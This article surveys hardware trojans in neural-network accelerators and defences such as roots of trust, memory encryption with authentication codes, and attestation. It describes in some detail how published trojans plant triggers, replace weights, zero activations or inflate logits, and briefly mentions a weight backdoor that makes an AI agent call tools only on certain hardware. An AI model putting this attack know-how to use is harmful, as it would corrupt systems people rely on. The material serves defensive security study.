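# Defences against hardware trojans in neural network chips: roots of trust, key-locked neurons and activation clipping

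## What a hardware trojan is and how neural network chips work

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry, made during design or manufacture. It can leak secrets, disable the chip or corrupt its results. In a chip that runs neural networks, a trojan can make a correct model give wrong answers. A car's camera system might read a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever a certain sticker is in view, even though the model file is the one its developers trained and tested.

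Engineers have several defences against hardware trojans. A root of trust is a small on-chip module that holds secret keys and checks the software and data that the chip loads. Key-locked neurons compute correctly only when the chip holds the right secret key. Activation clipping keeps the values inside a network within a fixed range, and low-precision number formats also limit how large a corrupted value can become. Several of these defences began as protection against theft or random faults. Whether they help against a trojan depends largely on where the trojan is in the chip and what it changes.

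### The path of a number through an accelerator

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes a list of input numbers x, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant called the bias. Training sets the weights and biases, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. The result is the neuron's pre-activation:

z = w·x + b

An activation function then turns z into the neuron's output, its activation. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero:

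a = max(z, 0)

Suppose a neuron has weights 0.5, −1 and 2, inputs 2, 1 and 1, and a bias of −0.5. Then z = 1 − 1 + 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and a is also 1.5.

An accelerator is a chip, or part of one, built to run this arithmetic quickly. The last weight in the example, the 2, starts in off-chip memory, usually DRAM (the ordinary main memory of a computer), because a large network's weights do not fit in the small memory on the chip. When the accelerator reaches that weight's layer, it fetches the weight over a bus into an on-chip buffer. From there the weight goes to a processing element, one of many small identical units that multiply, add or compare. The processing element multiplies the weight by its input and adds the product to a running total, while its neighbours do the same with other weights and inputs. Once the total includes every product and the bias, it is z. A small dedicated circuit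 then applies ReLU, for which it only has to check the sign of z.

In a step called the write-back, the activation, 1.5, goes back to the buffer, or to off-chip memory if the buffer is full. The next layer reads the value as one of its inputs, and the cycle repeats. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on accelerators and defences against them, notes that these movements generally follow a predetermined schedule, without the conditional branches of an ordinary program. This regularity makes it harder to infer data from timing, but it also lets anyone who knows the schedule predict which value will cross a given wire, and when.

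The last layer of a classifier produces logits, one score for each class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. If the logits are 2.1 for "cat", 3.4 for "dog" and −0.7 for "truck", the answer is "dog". Adding 2 to the "cat" score makes the answer "cat" without changing any of the model's weights.

Errors earlier on the path have less certain effects. If the weight 2 became −2, z would fall to −2.5 and the neuron would output zero, but thousands of other neurons might make up for it. Networks generally tolerate small random errors, as Lee and colleagues point out, so an attacker has to choose the errors carefully. A corrupted weight in memory affects every later input until someone reloads the model, whereas a corrupted activation affects only the current input.

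### Trigger and payload

Most trojans consist of a trigger, which detects a rare condition, and a payload, which does the harm when that condition occurs. "Trigger" is also the usual word for the input pattern that produces the condition, such as the sticker on the stop sign.

Tehranipoor (2021), in *Hardware Trojan*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Florida, gives a very small example. Three wires from the original circuit, here called p, q and r, feed a few extra gates. The output of those gates, T, is 1 only when p = 0, q = 1 and r = 1. The payload can be a single exclusive-or gate on some other wire that carries a bit S:

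S* = S ⊕ T

The bit S passes through unchanged while T is 0 and flips when T becomes 1. If S is the sign bit of a floating-point pre-activation, the flip changes 1.5 to −1.5, which ReLU then sets to zero.

Routine tests would soon expose a trigger on three wires, because if each wire is equally likely to carry 0 or 1, the trigger condition holds one time in eight. With 32 such wires, it holds about once in 4.3 billion patterns, and a million random tests would have roughly a 0.02% chance of hitting it. Testing every input is also impractical. Tehranipoor gives the example of an adder with 2<sup>65</sup> possible input combinations, which would take more than 300 years to test at 100 million tests a second. An attacker can make the condition rarer still by requiring several events in sequence or by adding a counter.

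Many of the accelerator trojans that Lee and colleagues survey are triggered by a rare data value or a specially prepared image, on the assumption that the attacker has some control over the network's inputs. Others are triggered by control signals, for instance when the accelerator accesses one memory address many times. A few are always on, and go unnoticed because their payload affects only certain images. The surveyed payloads affect most points on the path just described, including the weights, the arithmetic, the links between processing elements and the activations returning to memory.

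### Where a trojan can enter

Chip companies rarely design and make everything themselves. *An Overview of Hardware Security and Trust* (Hu, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes modern systems-on-chip as made up of hundreds, sometimes thousands, of design blocks from in-house teams, outside vendors and open-source repositories. A system integrator joins the blocks, design software translates the result into gates and then a physical layout, and a foundry manufactures the chip. An attacker has different knowledge and powers at each stage.

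| Stage | What an attacker there knows | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor of a bought-in block | The block in full, but perhaps little about the rest of the chip or the networks it will run | Anything inside the block |
| Maker of a design tool | Nothing about a particular customer's design in advance, though the tool itself can read each design it processes | The circuit, as the tool translates it from one form to the next |
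| System integrator, or a rogue employee | The whole design, and often its intended use | Any circuit, and the wiring between blocks |
| Foundry | The complete layout, but not necessarily what each part does | The masks and materials, and so the gates and transistors themselves |

A company that buys a block usually has no trustworthy copy to compare it with, only a written specification. The specification describes what the block should do, so it does little to rule out anything extra.

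The integrator's checks can fail, even when done properly, if a design tool has been compromised. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Krieg and colleagues modified an open-source tool for FPGAs, chips whose circuits the customer configures after manufacture by loading a file called a bitstream. One part of the modified tool inserted a small lookup table that behaved correctly in simulation. A later part found that table and changed its function while writing the bitstream, so the circuit loaded onto the chip would have differed from the one the designers simulated.

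A foundry can cause random failures without understanding the design, but to insert a targeted trojan it must first reverse engineer the layout to find the right wires. The change can be tiny. Some published trojans add no transistors and only alter the dopants, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves. Another, called A2, adds a single capacitor that collects charge from nearby wires as they switch. When the capacitor is full, it forces a chosen storage bit to the attacker's value. If the wires stop switching, the charge leaks away and the trojan resets.

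More than one of these parties may be dishonest. Tehranipoor reproduces a table by Xiao and colleagues that marks the block vendor, the chip developer and the foundry as trusted or untrusted. Malicious tools are counted under the developer. The table's seven attack models cover every combination except the one where all three parties are trusted. For an off-the-shelf chip, all three are marked as untrusted.

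Attackers who target accelerators also differ in how much they know about the model. A foundry that makes a general-purpose accelerator may not know which networks it will run. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes a much better informed attacker, a hardware supplier that receives a customer's trained model to deploy on a custom chip. The supplier can study the weights, alter them slightly and design the trojan to match. This assumption is plausible for the small, specialised devices the paper studies, and the paper explicitly excludes commercial GPUs.

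### Three kinds of attacker

Tampering with a finished system is a different problem from altering a chip's design before the chip is made. Lee and colleagues sort hardware attacks by how much of the system its owner can still trust.

Some attackers can reach only the off-chip memory and the bus, where they can read stored weights or flip bits in them. One method, Rowhammer, flips bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of memory, and needs no physical contact with the machine. An attacker who knows the model can pick the bits that matter most. In one study that Lee and colleagues cite, 10 to 20 well-chosen flips reduced a network to random guessing; in another, flipping about 20 bits by Rowhammer took no more than 100 seconds. Encrypting the memory makes such attacks harder but does not prevent them all. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential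 Computing* (2026) describes an attacker who controls a server, fits a device between the processor and its memory, and replays old encrypted data. That attack targeted server processors rather than accelerators.

Other attackers disturb a genuine chip while it runs. A glitch in the clock or power supply can make a circuit miss its timing and produce a wrong result, and a laser or electromagnetic pulse can flip a bit directly. Lee and colleagues report that, in one experiment, glitches in about 0.1% of clock cycles significantly reduced a network's accuracy, even though the attacker knew nothing about the model. Attackers do not always need physical access, because one cloud customer's circuit can cause power glitches in another's when they share an FPGA.

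A hardware trojan is a change an attacker makes to a chip before its owner receives it. Defences against memory tampering and glitches generally assume that the chip was made faithfully to its original design, which is false for a chip with a trojan. In memory encryption, for example, the secret key sits in a register on the chip, and on-chip circuits decrypt each block of weights and check it for tampering. A trojan placed between those circuits and the processing elements can change the weights after they pass the check, without raising an alarm. Good results against Rowhammer or clock glitches are therefore weak evidence that a defence works against trojans, unless the trojan corrupts the same values at a point the defence still covers.

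### Trojans in hardware and backdoors in weights

Machine learning researchers also use the word "trojan" for backdoor attacks, in which someone poisons a model's training data or edits its weights so that inputs with a certain pattern get the wrong answer. Lee and colleagues call these "neural trojans" to distinguish them from hardware trojans. Because the backdoor is in the model file, not the chip, every copy of the model contains it, it usually works on any chip, and a scan of the weights may find traces of it. A pure hardware trojan leaves the model file unchanged, so the same model gives the right answer on a chip without the trojan.

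A simple test is therefore to run the same model and input on two different chips and compare the outputs, but a mismatch does not prove that there is a trojan. *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a backdoor, demonstrated by the security company CertiK, that depends on floating-point differences. Chips can round and order their sums differently, so the same calculation may give slightly different results on each. The backdoor uses those differences to make an AI agent call tools on one kind of hardware and not on another. The malicious part is in the weights, so the chip can be genuine. HAMLOCK splits a single attack between slightly altered weights and a hardware trojan.

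### Known incidents

Reports describe possible backdoors in other kinds of chip. Hu and colleagues cite a 2012 report of a backdoor in a military-grade FPGA, where the debugging port allowed an attacker to retrieve the key that protected the chip's configuration. Amgain and colleagues cite the same case and a backdoor in secure boot modules, which check a device's software at start-up. A hidden function in a debugging port is not necessarily sabotage, since manufacturers build in privileged test access for their own use. Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that such incidents have not been widely observed in deep learning accelerators in the field.

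Recent news does not change that picture much. Lyngaas (2026), in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, covered new research on attacks against the hardware that runs major AI models, which is different from finding a trojan in a deployed chip. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, mentioned GPU memory exploits, server firmware bypasses and counterfeit chips. The first two can work against genuine hardware, and a counterfeit chip is a supply-chain failure but need not contain a trojan.

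The clearest recent case of hardware sabotage for profit involved cryptocurrency wallets, which are small devices that store the keys to a person's funds. Zetter (2026), in *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?*, reported that thieves took about $102 million from owners of Ledger wallets that contained hidden implants. An authorised reseller based in Malaysia had sold the wallets, and others with implants were then found in Germany. Trezor, a competitor, at first said it had no evidence of compromised devices. Zetter's *Trezor Wallets Also Compromised with Implants* (2026) reported that the hardware specialist Joe Grand had found implants in two Trezor devices and told the company in August. By December 5 Trezor had itself identified implants in three devices, as EconoTimes' *Trezor Identifies Implants in Three Safe 5 Devices* (2026) reported, while Ledger's investigations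 continued in Germany and the United Arab Emirates.

These implants were extra parts inside the case, not altered circuitry within a chip, so someone who opened the device could find them. But they show that criminals can get modified hardware to customers through legitimate sellers. Trojans in accelerators might be rare because adding a part to a finished product is probably far easier than corrupting a chip design or a foundry's masks. Still, the lack of known cases is only modest reassurance. A well-made trojan passes normal tests and rarely acts, and Amgain and colleagues argue that the chip's owner would probably blame the resulting failure on a random hardware glitch.

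## How trojans in accelerators make a network misclassify

Almost no trojans are known in deployed accelerators, so defenders have to learn from those researchers have designed. These designs differ in size, cost and purpose, but the choice of defence depends mainly on where in the computation the payload acts. Clipping activations, for instance, does not help if the trojan changes the network's final scores.

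Surveys often group the attacks differently. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) sorts them by what the attacker uses: the training data, the model, a software library, individual neurons or the hardware. Its hardware group includes trojans in the memory controller and the arithmetic circuits, and faults that an attacker injects into a genuine chip, so a defence that stops one attack in the group may be useless against another.

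Published trojans change the weights as the chip loads them, the data passing through the memory controller, the outputs of hidden neurons (those before the last layer), or the final logits. Researchers judge these trojans mainly by clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the network classifies correctly, and it should barely drop if the trojan is to stay hidden. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's chosen answer, or any wrong answer if the attack is untargeted.

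### Weights on their way into the chip

In *Evil from Within* (2023; presented at the security conference ACSAC in 2024), Warnecke, Speith and colleagues put a trojan into a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx and ran it on an FPGA. The trojan made a traffic-sign recognition network read a stop sign as a right-of-way sign whenever a certain patch was in the picture.

The trojan is in the circuit that loads weights from off-chip memory into the on-chip buffer. When data arrives from certain memory addresses, the trojan replaces a few of the weights with the attacker's values. The processing elements then do correct arithmetic on a network that contains a backdoor. The weights in off-chip memory never change, so the model passes a signature check, and a scan of the model file doesn't detect the backdoor.

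Designers usually finish an accelerator before anyone has trained the models it will run, so Warnecke and colleagues made their trojan programmable. It does nothing when the chip leaves the factory. To arm it, someone must later extract the model from a device, work out which weights to replace, and load the new values into the trojan, perhaps through a software update or during a visit to a car workshop. Different people could insert the trojan and arm it, and an attacker could put it in every car but arm it in only a few. The attack is difficult because it requires corrupting the supply chain and then gaining access to the finished product, but the researchers think nation-states and large multinationals could manage it.

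A trojan has little room to store weights, so the backdoor must change very few of them. The researchers altered only the network's last layer, using 30 of their own photographs of stop signs and none of the original training data. The patch covered 6.25% of the image. In software, changing seven weights was enough for a 90% success rate. However, the accelerator stores weights as 8-bit integers, and converting them to this format (quantization) weakened the backdoor. On the chip, changing 30 weights gave a success rate of 78.15%. The rate levelled off at about 83% between 40 changes and 100, the most the researchers tried.

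The paper gives the 30 weights as 0.069% of the model's parameters, which fits the size of the last layer alone, not the whole network. Clean accuracy was about 94% with or without the backdoor. Quantization had already reduced it from 97.43% to 94.49%, so a user who noticed the drop could have attributed it to quantization. The 30-weight version of the backdoor made the accelerator's circuitry 0.24% larger and did not slow the accelerator down.

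Low precision also limited the attacker's choice of weights. One method needed only two changed weights in software, but their new values were so large that they stretched the range the 8-bit integers had to cover. After rounding, 43,739 weights differed from the originals, far too many for the trojan to store. The researchers had to use a method that made smaller changes to more weights, and the attack still worked.

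In the demonstration, the researchers loaded the replacement weights by reconfiguring the FPGA, which is impossible on a chip with fixed circuits. They argue that the attack would work on such chips if the trojan had its own programming interface, but they did not build one. As a countermeasure, they suggest shuffling the order in which weights reach the accelerator so that the trojan could no longer target the right ones. This would disable the trojan without revealing its presence.

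### The memory controller

Every number sent between an accelerator and its off-chip memory passes through the memory controller, a block that chip companies often buy from an outside vendor. *Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2019) considered an attacker who supplies only this block and has no information about the model. The rest of the chip, the software and the model are genuine. *Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) extended the trojan so that it could also force an answer the attacker chose.

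The trojan first has to find the input image in the traffic on the memory bus. In AlexNet, an early image network, the image makes up only 1.23% of that traffic. The trojan can still find it because the accelerator runs on a regular schedule. Most image networks end with fully connected layers, in which each neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before. These layers read many weights and write few results, so the trojan can recognise them by their unusually high ratio of reads to writes. Once the last of them has finished, the next thing the chip fetches must be a new image.

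The trigger is a picture of a fractal, a shape that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales. The repeating pattern usually survives the camera's noise and the software that resizes and crops each picture, whereas a sticker that relied on exact pixel values would not. In Hu, Zhao and colleagues' tests, the trojan detected the fractal almost every time after light processing, and 91% of the time after heavy cropping, rotation and blurring combined. About one in 5,000 ordinary pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs, set it off by accident. Adding a second reference pattern to the detection circuit removed these false alarms.

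In the untargeted attack, the payload sets some of the activations to zero as the chip writes them back to memory. Zeros are easy to produce in hardware, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the network. These errors are larger and more numerous than the small random ones that networks tolerate. When the researchers zeroed 30% of the values in the convolutional layers (which scan the image for local patterns) of the ResNet-34 network, it lost 95% of its original accuracy. In fully connected layers, the accuracy loss grew roughly in line with the share of zeros, which would let an attacker choose how much damage to do.

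The trojan forces a particular answer by changing the image on its way from memory to the processing elements. It blanks out part of the image and inserts a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, which the attacker has prepared in advance to push the network as strongly as possible towards the chosen class. In tests, patches prepared using four well-known networks succeeded more than 80% of the time on those networks and more than 60% of the time on four others not used in the preparation. Without the blanking, patches this small worked less than 2% of the time.

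The targeted version takes up 0.24% of the memory controller's area and about 0.00065% of the area of a large data-centre accelerator. The attack has not been run on a manufactured chip. The area figures are estimates from design software, and the researchers simulated the payload's effect in a software model of each network.

Zhao and colleagues mention one possible countermeasure, oblivious RAM, which disguises the pattern of memory accesses. It adds so many extra accesses that they consider it impractical for accelerators. Ordinary memory encryption could help if the chip encrypts data before it reaches the controller, because the trojan would read only encrypted values. If encryption happens inside the controller, or between the controller and memory, the trojan can still read and change the plain values.

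### Hidden neurons

*Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) is one of the earliest studies of the subject. The attacker is in the supply chain of a chip with a trained network built into it. They can therefore read the whole architecture and all the weights, but they have no training or test data. The attacker picks one input, and the trojan makes the network misclassify it by changing the outputs of a few neurons in one layer.

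The choice of neurons comes down to calculus. For each neuron in the layer, the attacker calculates how much a small change in its activation would change each class's score:

∂(score for class c) / ∂(activation of neuron i)

A neuron is a good target if changing its output lowers the correct class's score and raises another's. The attacker alters the most influential neuron, recalculates, and repeats this until the network's classification of a chosen input changes. The trigger is the set of values that the chosen input produces just before the altered layer.

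The study's best-known figure is that altering an average of 0.03% of the neurons in one layer was enough for an untargeted attack, which aims only to cause a wrong answer. That layer was the fifth of seven in a network for handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It had 5,880 neurons, so 0.03% is fewer than two. Forcing a chosen answer took 0.39%, or about 23 neurons. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the untargeted attack altered 0.15% of the fifth layer, which had only 1,024 neurons, so again it was one or two. In the output layer, which has one neuron for each of ten classes, changing a single neuron was enough on both datasets.

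Clements and Lao tested the attack only in software. They sketched possible circuits but did not build or measure any. They report that the network's answers to ordinary test images never changed, as one would expect of a trojan designed to respond to a single input. Making a sticker work on any stop sign is harder, because the same sticker produces different internal values in different pictures. Amgain and colleagues argue that recognising the sticker from hidden activations in this way would take a much larger circuit.

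Clements and Lao also compared networks with different activation functions. ReLU has no upper limit, while tanh always gives a value between −1 and 1. In one set of targeted attacks on the MNIST network's fifth layer, the trojan had to alter 0.09% of the neurons (about 5) with ReLU and 1.51% (about 89) with tanh. The attack still succeeded 96% of the time with tanh. Limiting each neuron's output thus made the trojan bigger, and perhaps easier to find, but did not stop it. This is only indirect evidence about activation clipping, since tanh also changes how the network behaves within its range. Clipping also would not limit a trojan placed inside or after the clipping circuit.

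Other designs prepare the network for the trojan during training. In Hu-Fu, a 2018 attack by Li and colleagues that Jin and colleagues describe, the attacker first trains part of a network to contain a backdoor, then trains the rest to cancel it out. A switch in the hardware selects the output of the malicious part alone. This uses up much of the network. In one example that Amgain and colleagues cite, five of the nine weights in each small filter belonged to the malicious part. They add that the switch often depends on an external wire, so the attacker needs physical access to the device. Not every such attack needs extra circuitry. *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (2023) produces backdoors by giving a locked accelerator a carefully chosen wrong key.

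### The final logits

A trojan that acts on the logits only has to make one score higher than the others. Because no layers follow the logits, the attacker doesn't need to predict how the change will spread. Recognising the trigger is difficult, however, because by that stage it is spread across thousands of intermediate values.

HAMLOCK, which Amgain and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, solves this by having the model detect the trigger. The attacker edits at most three neurons so that their activations become unusually high when a square of 3 by 3 pixels is in the image. These neurons have almost no effect on the model's answer, so on a chip without the trojan the model classifies the image correctly even when it contains the square. On the compromised chip, one small circuit checks these neurons' activations. If they are high enough, a second circuit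 raises the logit of the attacker's chosen class.

Both circuits can be tiny because of how computers store numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent, which sets its rough size, and 23 for the remaining digits. The trojan can detect an unusually large activation by checking only the exponent, or in the simplest version only the sign. The payload also changes the exponent. In the earlier example, where the logits were 2.1 for "cat" and 3.4 for "dog", adding 3 to the exponent of the "cat" score multiplies it by eight, to 16.8, which makes it higher than the "dog" score.

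The attacker needs access to both the model and the hardware. A hardware supplier that receives a customer's model has both. The customer may also download a model that the attacker has already altered and send it to the attacker's factory. On a chip built for one model, the trojan sits next to the circuits that compute the edited neurons. On a more general accelerator, it sits in a few processing elements, and the attacker's software has to assign the edited neurons' computations to those elements.

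Amgain and colleagues tested three standard image networks on four datasets. In some tests they edited one neuron in the first layer, and in others three neurons in three randomly chosen layers.

| Dataset | Largest loss of clean accuracy (percentage points) | Highest attack success rate without the trojaned hardware | Attack success rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.4 | 0.1% | 100% |
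| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 1.0 | 0.2% | 96.8–100% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1.8 | 0.6% | 93.6–100% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 classes) | 2.8 | 0.1% | 93.0–100% |

The attack always succeeded when it edited one neuron. Editing three was slightly less reliable, because in deeper layers the attacker has no direct access to the trigger's pixels. The three-neuron version is meant for cases where a defender inspects the first layer closely.

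The trojan added at most 0.10% to the chip's area, but the percentage increase in power depended on the design. A small accelerator for the VGG-16 network used 0.70 milliwatts, and the three-neuron trojan increased that by 3.39%. The same trojan added about 0.01% to a ResNet-18 design that used 187 milliwatts. The paper calls the overhead negligible, which is true for area but less clearly true for power on the smallest chips.

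Detectors that examine the model failed to catch HAMLOCK, which splits the attack between model and hardware. Neural Cleanse looks for a small pattern that pushes images into one class, and MNTD is a classifier trained to tell backdoored models from clean ones. Neither flagged any HAMLOCK models, but they also missed DFBA, a conventional backdoor that Amgain and colleagues used for comparison, so the split may not be why they failed. Two other detectors, IBD-PSC and TED, look for triggered images instead of backdoored models. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.89 and 1 against DFBA and about 0.5 against HAMLOCK. This is much better evidence that the split hides the attack. These detectors miss the triggered images because the model classifies them correctly without the trojaned hardware.

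Two detectors, STRIP and BBCaL, mostly did no better than chance on the complete system with the trojan active, where wrong answers did occur, but they were also poor at detecting DFBA. Retraining the model or removing its least active neurons helped little, and the attack still succeeded at least 89.5% of the time. Retraining may even preserve the trigger, because a triggered image with a correct answer looks like a good training example.

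HAMLOCK's success rates apply to image classifiers, and the attack is meant only for small custom chips. The area and power figures come from design software for a 45-nanometre process, and the researchers did not manufacture a chip or run any hardware tests. They argue that random inputs would almost never produce the internal state that sets off the trojan, and that normal variation between chips would hide its power use. Both claims are plausible but unproven. The networks used 32-bit floating-point numbers, whereas many small accelerators use 8-bit integers, which have no exponent for the trojan to read. An attacker could probably compare integers instead, but the researchers did not test this.

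*FINN-Tro* (2026) shows that a trojan in the last layer can work in a low-precision network. It targets FINN, a tool that turns a quantized network into an accelerator for an FPGA. The attacker inserts the trojan while FINN generates the circuit, without changing the original model or its weights. The trojan can add to a logit, subtract from one or swap two. The design tools gave no warning, and on a real FPGA board the trojan reduced accuracy as intended while the accelerator ran at almost its normal speed. A counter triggers the trojan regardless of the image, so the attacker can decide how often the network fails but cannot make it fail at a particular stop sign. The paper leaves triggers that depend on the input to future work.

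### Four properties that matter for defence

The table compares these trojans by what the attacker must know about the model, whether the stored model changes, whether the attack needs unusually large values, and where the payload acts.

| Trojan | Knowledge of the model | Stored model changed? | Unusually large values needed? | Where the payload acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnecke and colleagues | The exact weights, but only after the chip is in use | No | No, the replacement weights fit the 8-bit range | Weights entering the on-chip buffer |
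| Zhao and colleagues, untargeted | None | No | No, it writes zeros | Activations going to memory |
| Hu, Zhao and colleagues, targeted | None, though the attacker prepares the patch on similar networks | No | No, it alters part of the image | Image data coming from memory |
| Clements and Lao | Architecture and all weights | No | No, but a limit on values means altering more neurons | Hidden activations |
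| HAMLOCK | Architecture and weights, and the ability to edit them | Yes, in one to three neurons | Partly: some versions need a high activation to fire | Final logits |
| *FINN-Tro* | Little for a logit swap | No | Not for a swap | Last layer |

Keeping the model secret would hinder an attacker who has to choose particular weights or neurons, but not one who writes zeros or swaps two scores. It is also no use if the customer gives the model to the attacker for deployment.

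HAMLOCK is the only one of these attacks that alters the stored model. A customer who trained the model could therefore detect the change by comparing the weights on the chip with the originals, unless the attacker also built the circuit that makes the comparison. Reloading the original weights would probably disable the trojan, because the edited neurons would no longer signal the trigger. A customer who downloaded an already altered model has no clean original to compare it with.

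Few of these trojans rely on extreme values, so limits on values look less promising against them. A trojan can change the prediction by making one logit larger than the others, without pushing it outside its normal range. In the "cat" and "dog" example, a logit of 3.5 would have worked as well as 16.8. Clipping might still interfere with the versions of HAMLOCK that depend on a very high activation, if the limit applies before the trojan reads the value, but none of these studies tested that.

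## What an on-chip root of trust checks and what it cannot see

Most of the trojans in the previous section act inside the chip without changing the stored model. A root of trust mainly protects the firmware, the model file and the data in off-chip memory, which all come from outside the chip. It is a strong defence against people who tamper with these, but it does little against a trojan in the accelerator's own circuits.

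### From the device key to the signed model

Every chip with a root of trust has its own secret key. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examines how this key is handled in NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU. The factory burns the key into fuses on the chip, and only one small security processor can read them. NVIDIA also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine GPU. A customer can have the chip sign some data and check the signature against the certificate. A counterfeit chip fails this check because it has no certified key.

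Verified boot, also called secure boot, protects the firmware. When the chip powers on, it runs a short program from read-only memory, which nobody can rewrite after manufacture. The program checks the signature on the next piece of firmware against a public key stored on the chip, and runs that firmware only if the signature is valid. Each piece of firmware then checks the next in the same way. This stops the chip from running firmware that an attacker has replaced or sent as a false update.

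Many chips also hash each piece of firmware before running it. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and changing even one bit of the file gives a completely different hash. MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *Mjolnir*, describe how a standard called DICE uses these hashes. The chip combines its permanent secret with the hash to derive a new key:

key = f(device secret, hash of firmware)

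Modified firmware has a different hash, so it gets a different key and cannot produce the original firmware's signatures, even if an attacker manages to run it.

The signature check needs protection too, because a well-timed glitch could flip its result from "invalid" to "valid". The early boot code of OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, represents true and false as 1849 and 468 instead of 1 and 0. These numbers differ in eight bits, so a single flipped bit cannot turn one into the other. The code also repeats important comparisons.

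The same method works for a neural network. The developer hashes the model file and signs the hash, and the root of trust checks the signature before the accelerator uses the model. This detects changes made to the weights on a server, during a download or on the device's disk. However, a faulty model still has a valid signature after its developer has released a better one, so the signature check alone would accept it. For firmware, roots of trust prevent this by storing a minimum version number and rejecting anything older, and a model would need a similar rule.

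### A changed weight in off-chip memory

The signature check covers the model when it arrives. The weights are then stored in off-chip memory, and the accelerator may fetch them again for every input. An attacker on the memory bus can change a weight after the signature check, so the chip has to check each block of memory on every read.

Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *GuardNN*, designed an accelerator that does this. Before a block leaves the chip, an encryption engine combines it with a string of random-looking bits called a pad. The pad depends on a secret key, the block's address and a version number that increases with every write:

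stored data = weight ⊕ pad(key, address, version)

To decrypt the block, the chip computes the same pad and applies it again.

Encryption of this kind hides a weight but does not stop anyone from changing it. The neuron in the earlier example has weights 0.5, −1 and 2. In floating point, 2 and −2 differ only in their first bit. An attacker without the key can flip the first bit of the encrypted 2, which flips the same bit of the decrypted weight. The accelerator then reads −2, and the neuron outputs zero instead of 1.5.

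The chip therefore stores an authentication code with each block:

code = MAC(key, weight, address, version)

A message authentication code (MAC) can be computed only with the key. When the accelerator reads the altered weight, it computes the code for −2 and rejects the block because the result doesn't match the stored code for 2. The attacker could also overwrite the stored code, but would have to guess the new one. An Intel design that Hua and colleagues used for comparison has 56-bit codes, which give a guess about one chance in 72 quadrillion of being right.

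Including the address in the code stops an attacker from swapping two valid blocks. The version number stops replay. If an attacker copies a block and its code at version 7 and puts them back after the chip has written version 8, the old code fails because the chip now checks for version 8.

The chip must protect the version numbers from the attacker. An ordinary processor writes to memory in an unpredictable order, so it needs a version number for every block. It stores these numbers off the chip and protects them with a tree of hashes whose root stays on the chip. This adds many memory accesses. GuardNN avoids the tree because a neural network writes its data in a fixed order. One on-chip counter holds the number of the current input, and another counts the writes since that input arrived. Together they give every write of activations a unique version number. The weights do not change during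 inference, so they can all share one version number.

### What attestation reports

The customer often cannot observe these checks because the chip is in someone else's data centre. Attestation gives the customer signed evidence of what the chip has loaded.

An H100 sends a report with 64 records, each containing the hash of one component, such as firmware or a configuration. The customer's software checks the report's signature through a chain of five certificates that ends with NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses a local copy of the root certificate, so a compromised driver cannot supply a false one, and it checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate in the chain is no longer valid. It then compares the hashes with the values NVIDIA publishes. A mismatch reveals outdated or modified firmware, or a wrong setting.

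GuardNN's attestation also covers the computation. The accelerator keeps hashes of the weights, the input and the sequence of instructions it receives from the host processor, and signs them together with a hash of the output. A malicious host can still send the wrong instructions, but their signed hash would then differ from the one the customer expects, so the customer doesn't need to trust the host.

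### What the protection costs

Hua and colleagues built part of GuardNN on an FPGA and simulated the rest. The FPGA version encrypted the memory but did not authenticate it, so it would have missed the flipped bit in the example. GuardNN offers this encryption-only mode for customers who mainly want privacy, since a wrong result does not reveal their data. The FPGA version ran four image networks between 0.2% and 3.1% slower than the unprotected accelerator, mainly because the encryption engines could not keep up with the memory.

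To measure the cost of authentication, they simulated an accelerator modelled on Google's first TPU.

| Protection | Extra time for inference | Extra time for training |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's processor design, encryption and authentication | 25% | 29% |
| GuardNN, encryption and authentication | 5% | 7% |
| GuardNN, encryption only | 4% | 5% |

The paper's text gives the 5% as "1.05%", but its comparison table shows that 1.05 is a ratio. GuardNN is faster because it adds only 2.4% more memory accesses during inference, compared with 35.3% for the Intel design. It avoids storing version numbers and needs fewer authentication codes, because each code covers a whole block of the size the accelerator normally moves. *Seculator* (2022) describes a later accelerator that reduces the number of codes further.

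None of these experiments involved a trojan. GuardNN requires a trusted manufacturer to design the accelerator, make it and install its key. The results therefore measure the overhead of protecting against a hostile host or memory bus.

DeepAttest was built for a different customer, the company that makes the device. It prevents people from running unauthorised models on the company's hardware. Chen, Fu and colleagues, in *Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Systems via Hardware/Software Co-design*, explain how it ties a device to models that carry its fingerprint. The company briefly retrains each approved model so that the weights of a chosen layer contain the fingerprint. The retraining minimises

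L = L₀ + λ · MSE(f − Xw)

Here L₀ is the ordinary training loss, which keeps the model accurate, and MSE is the mean squared error. In the second term, f is the fingerprint, w contains averaged weights from the marked layer, and X is a secret matrix. The constant λ, which was 0.1 in the experiments, sets how strongly training pushes Xw towards f.
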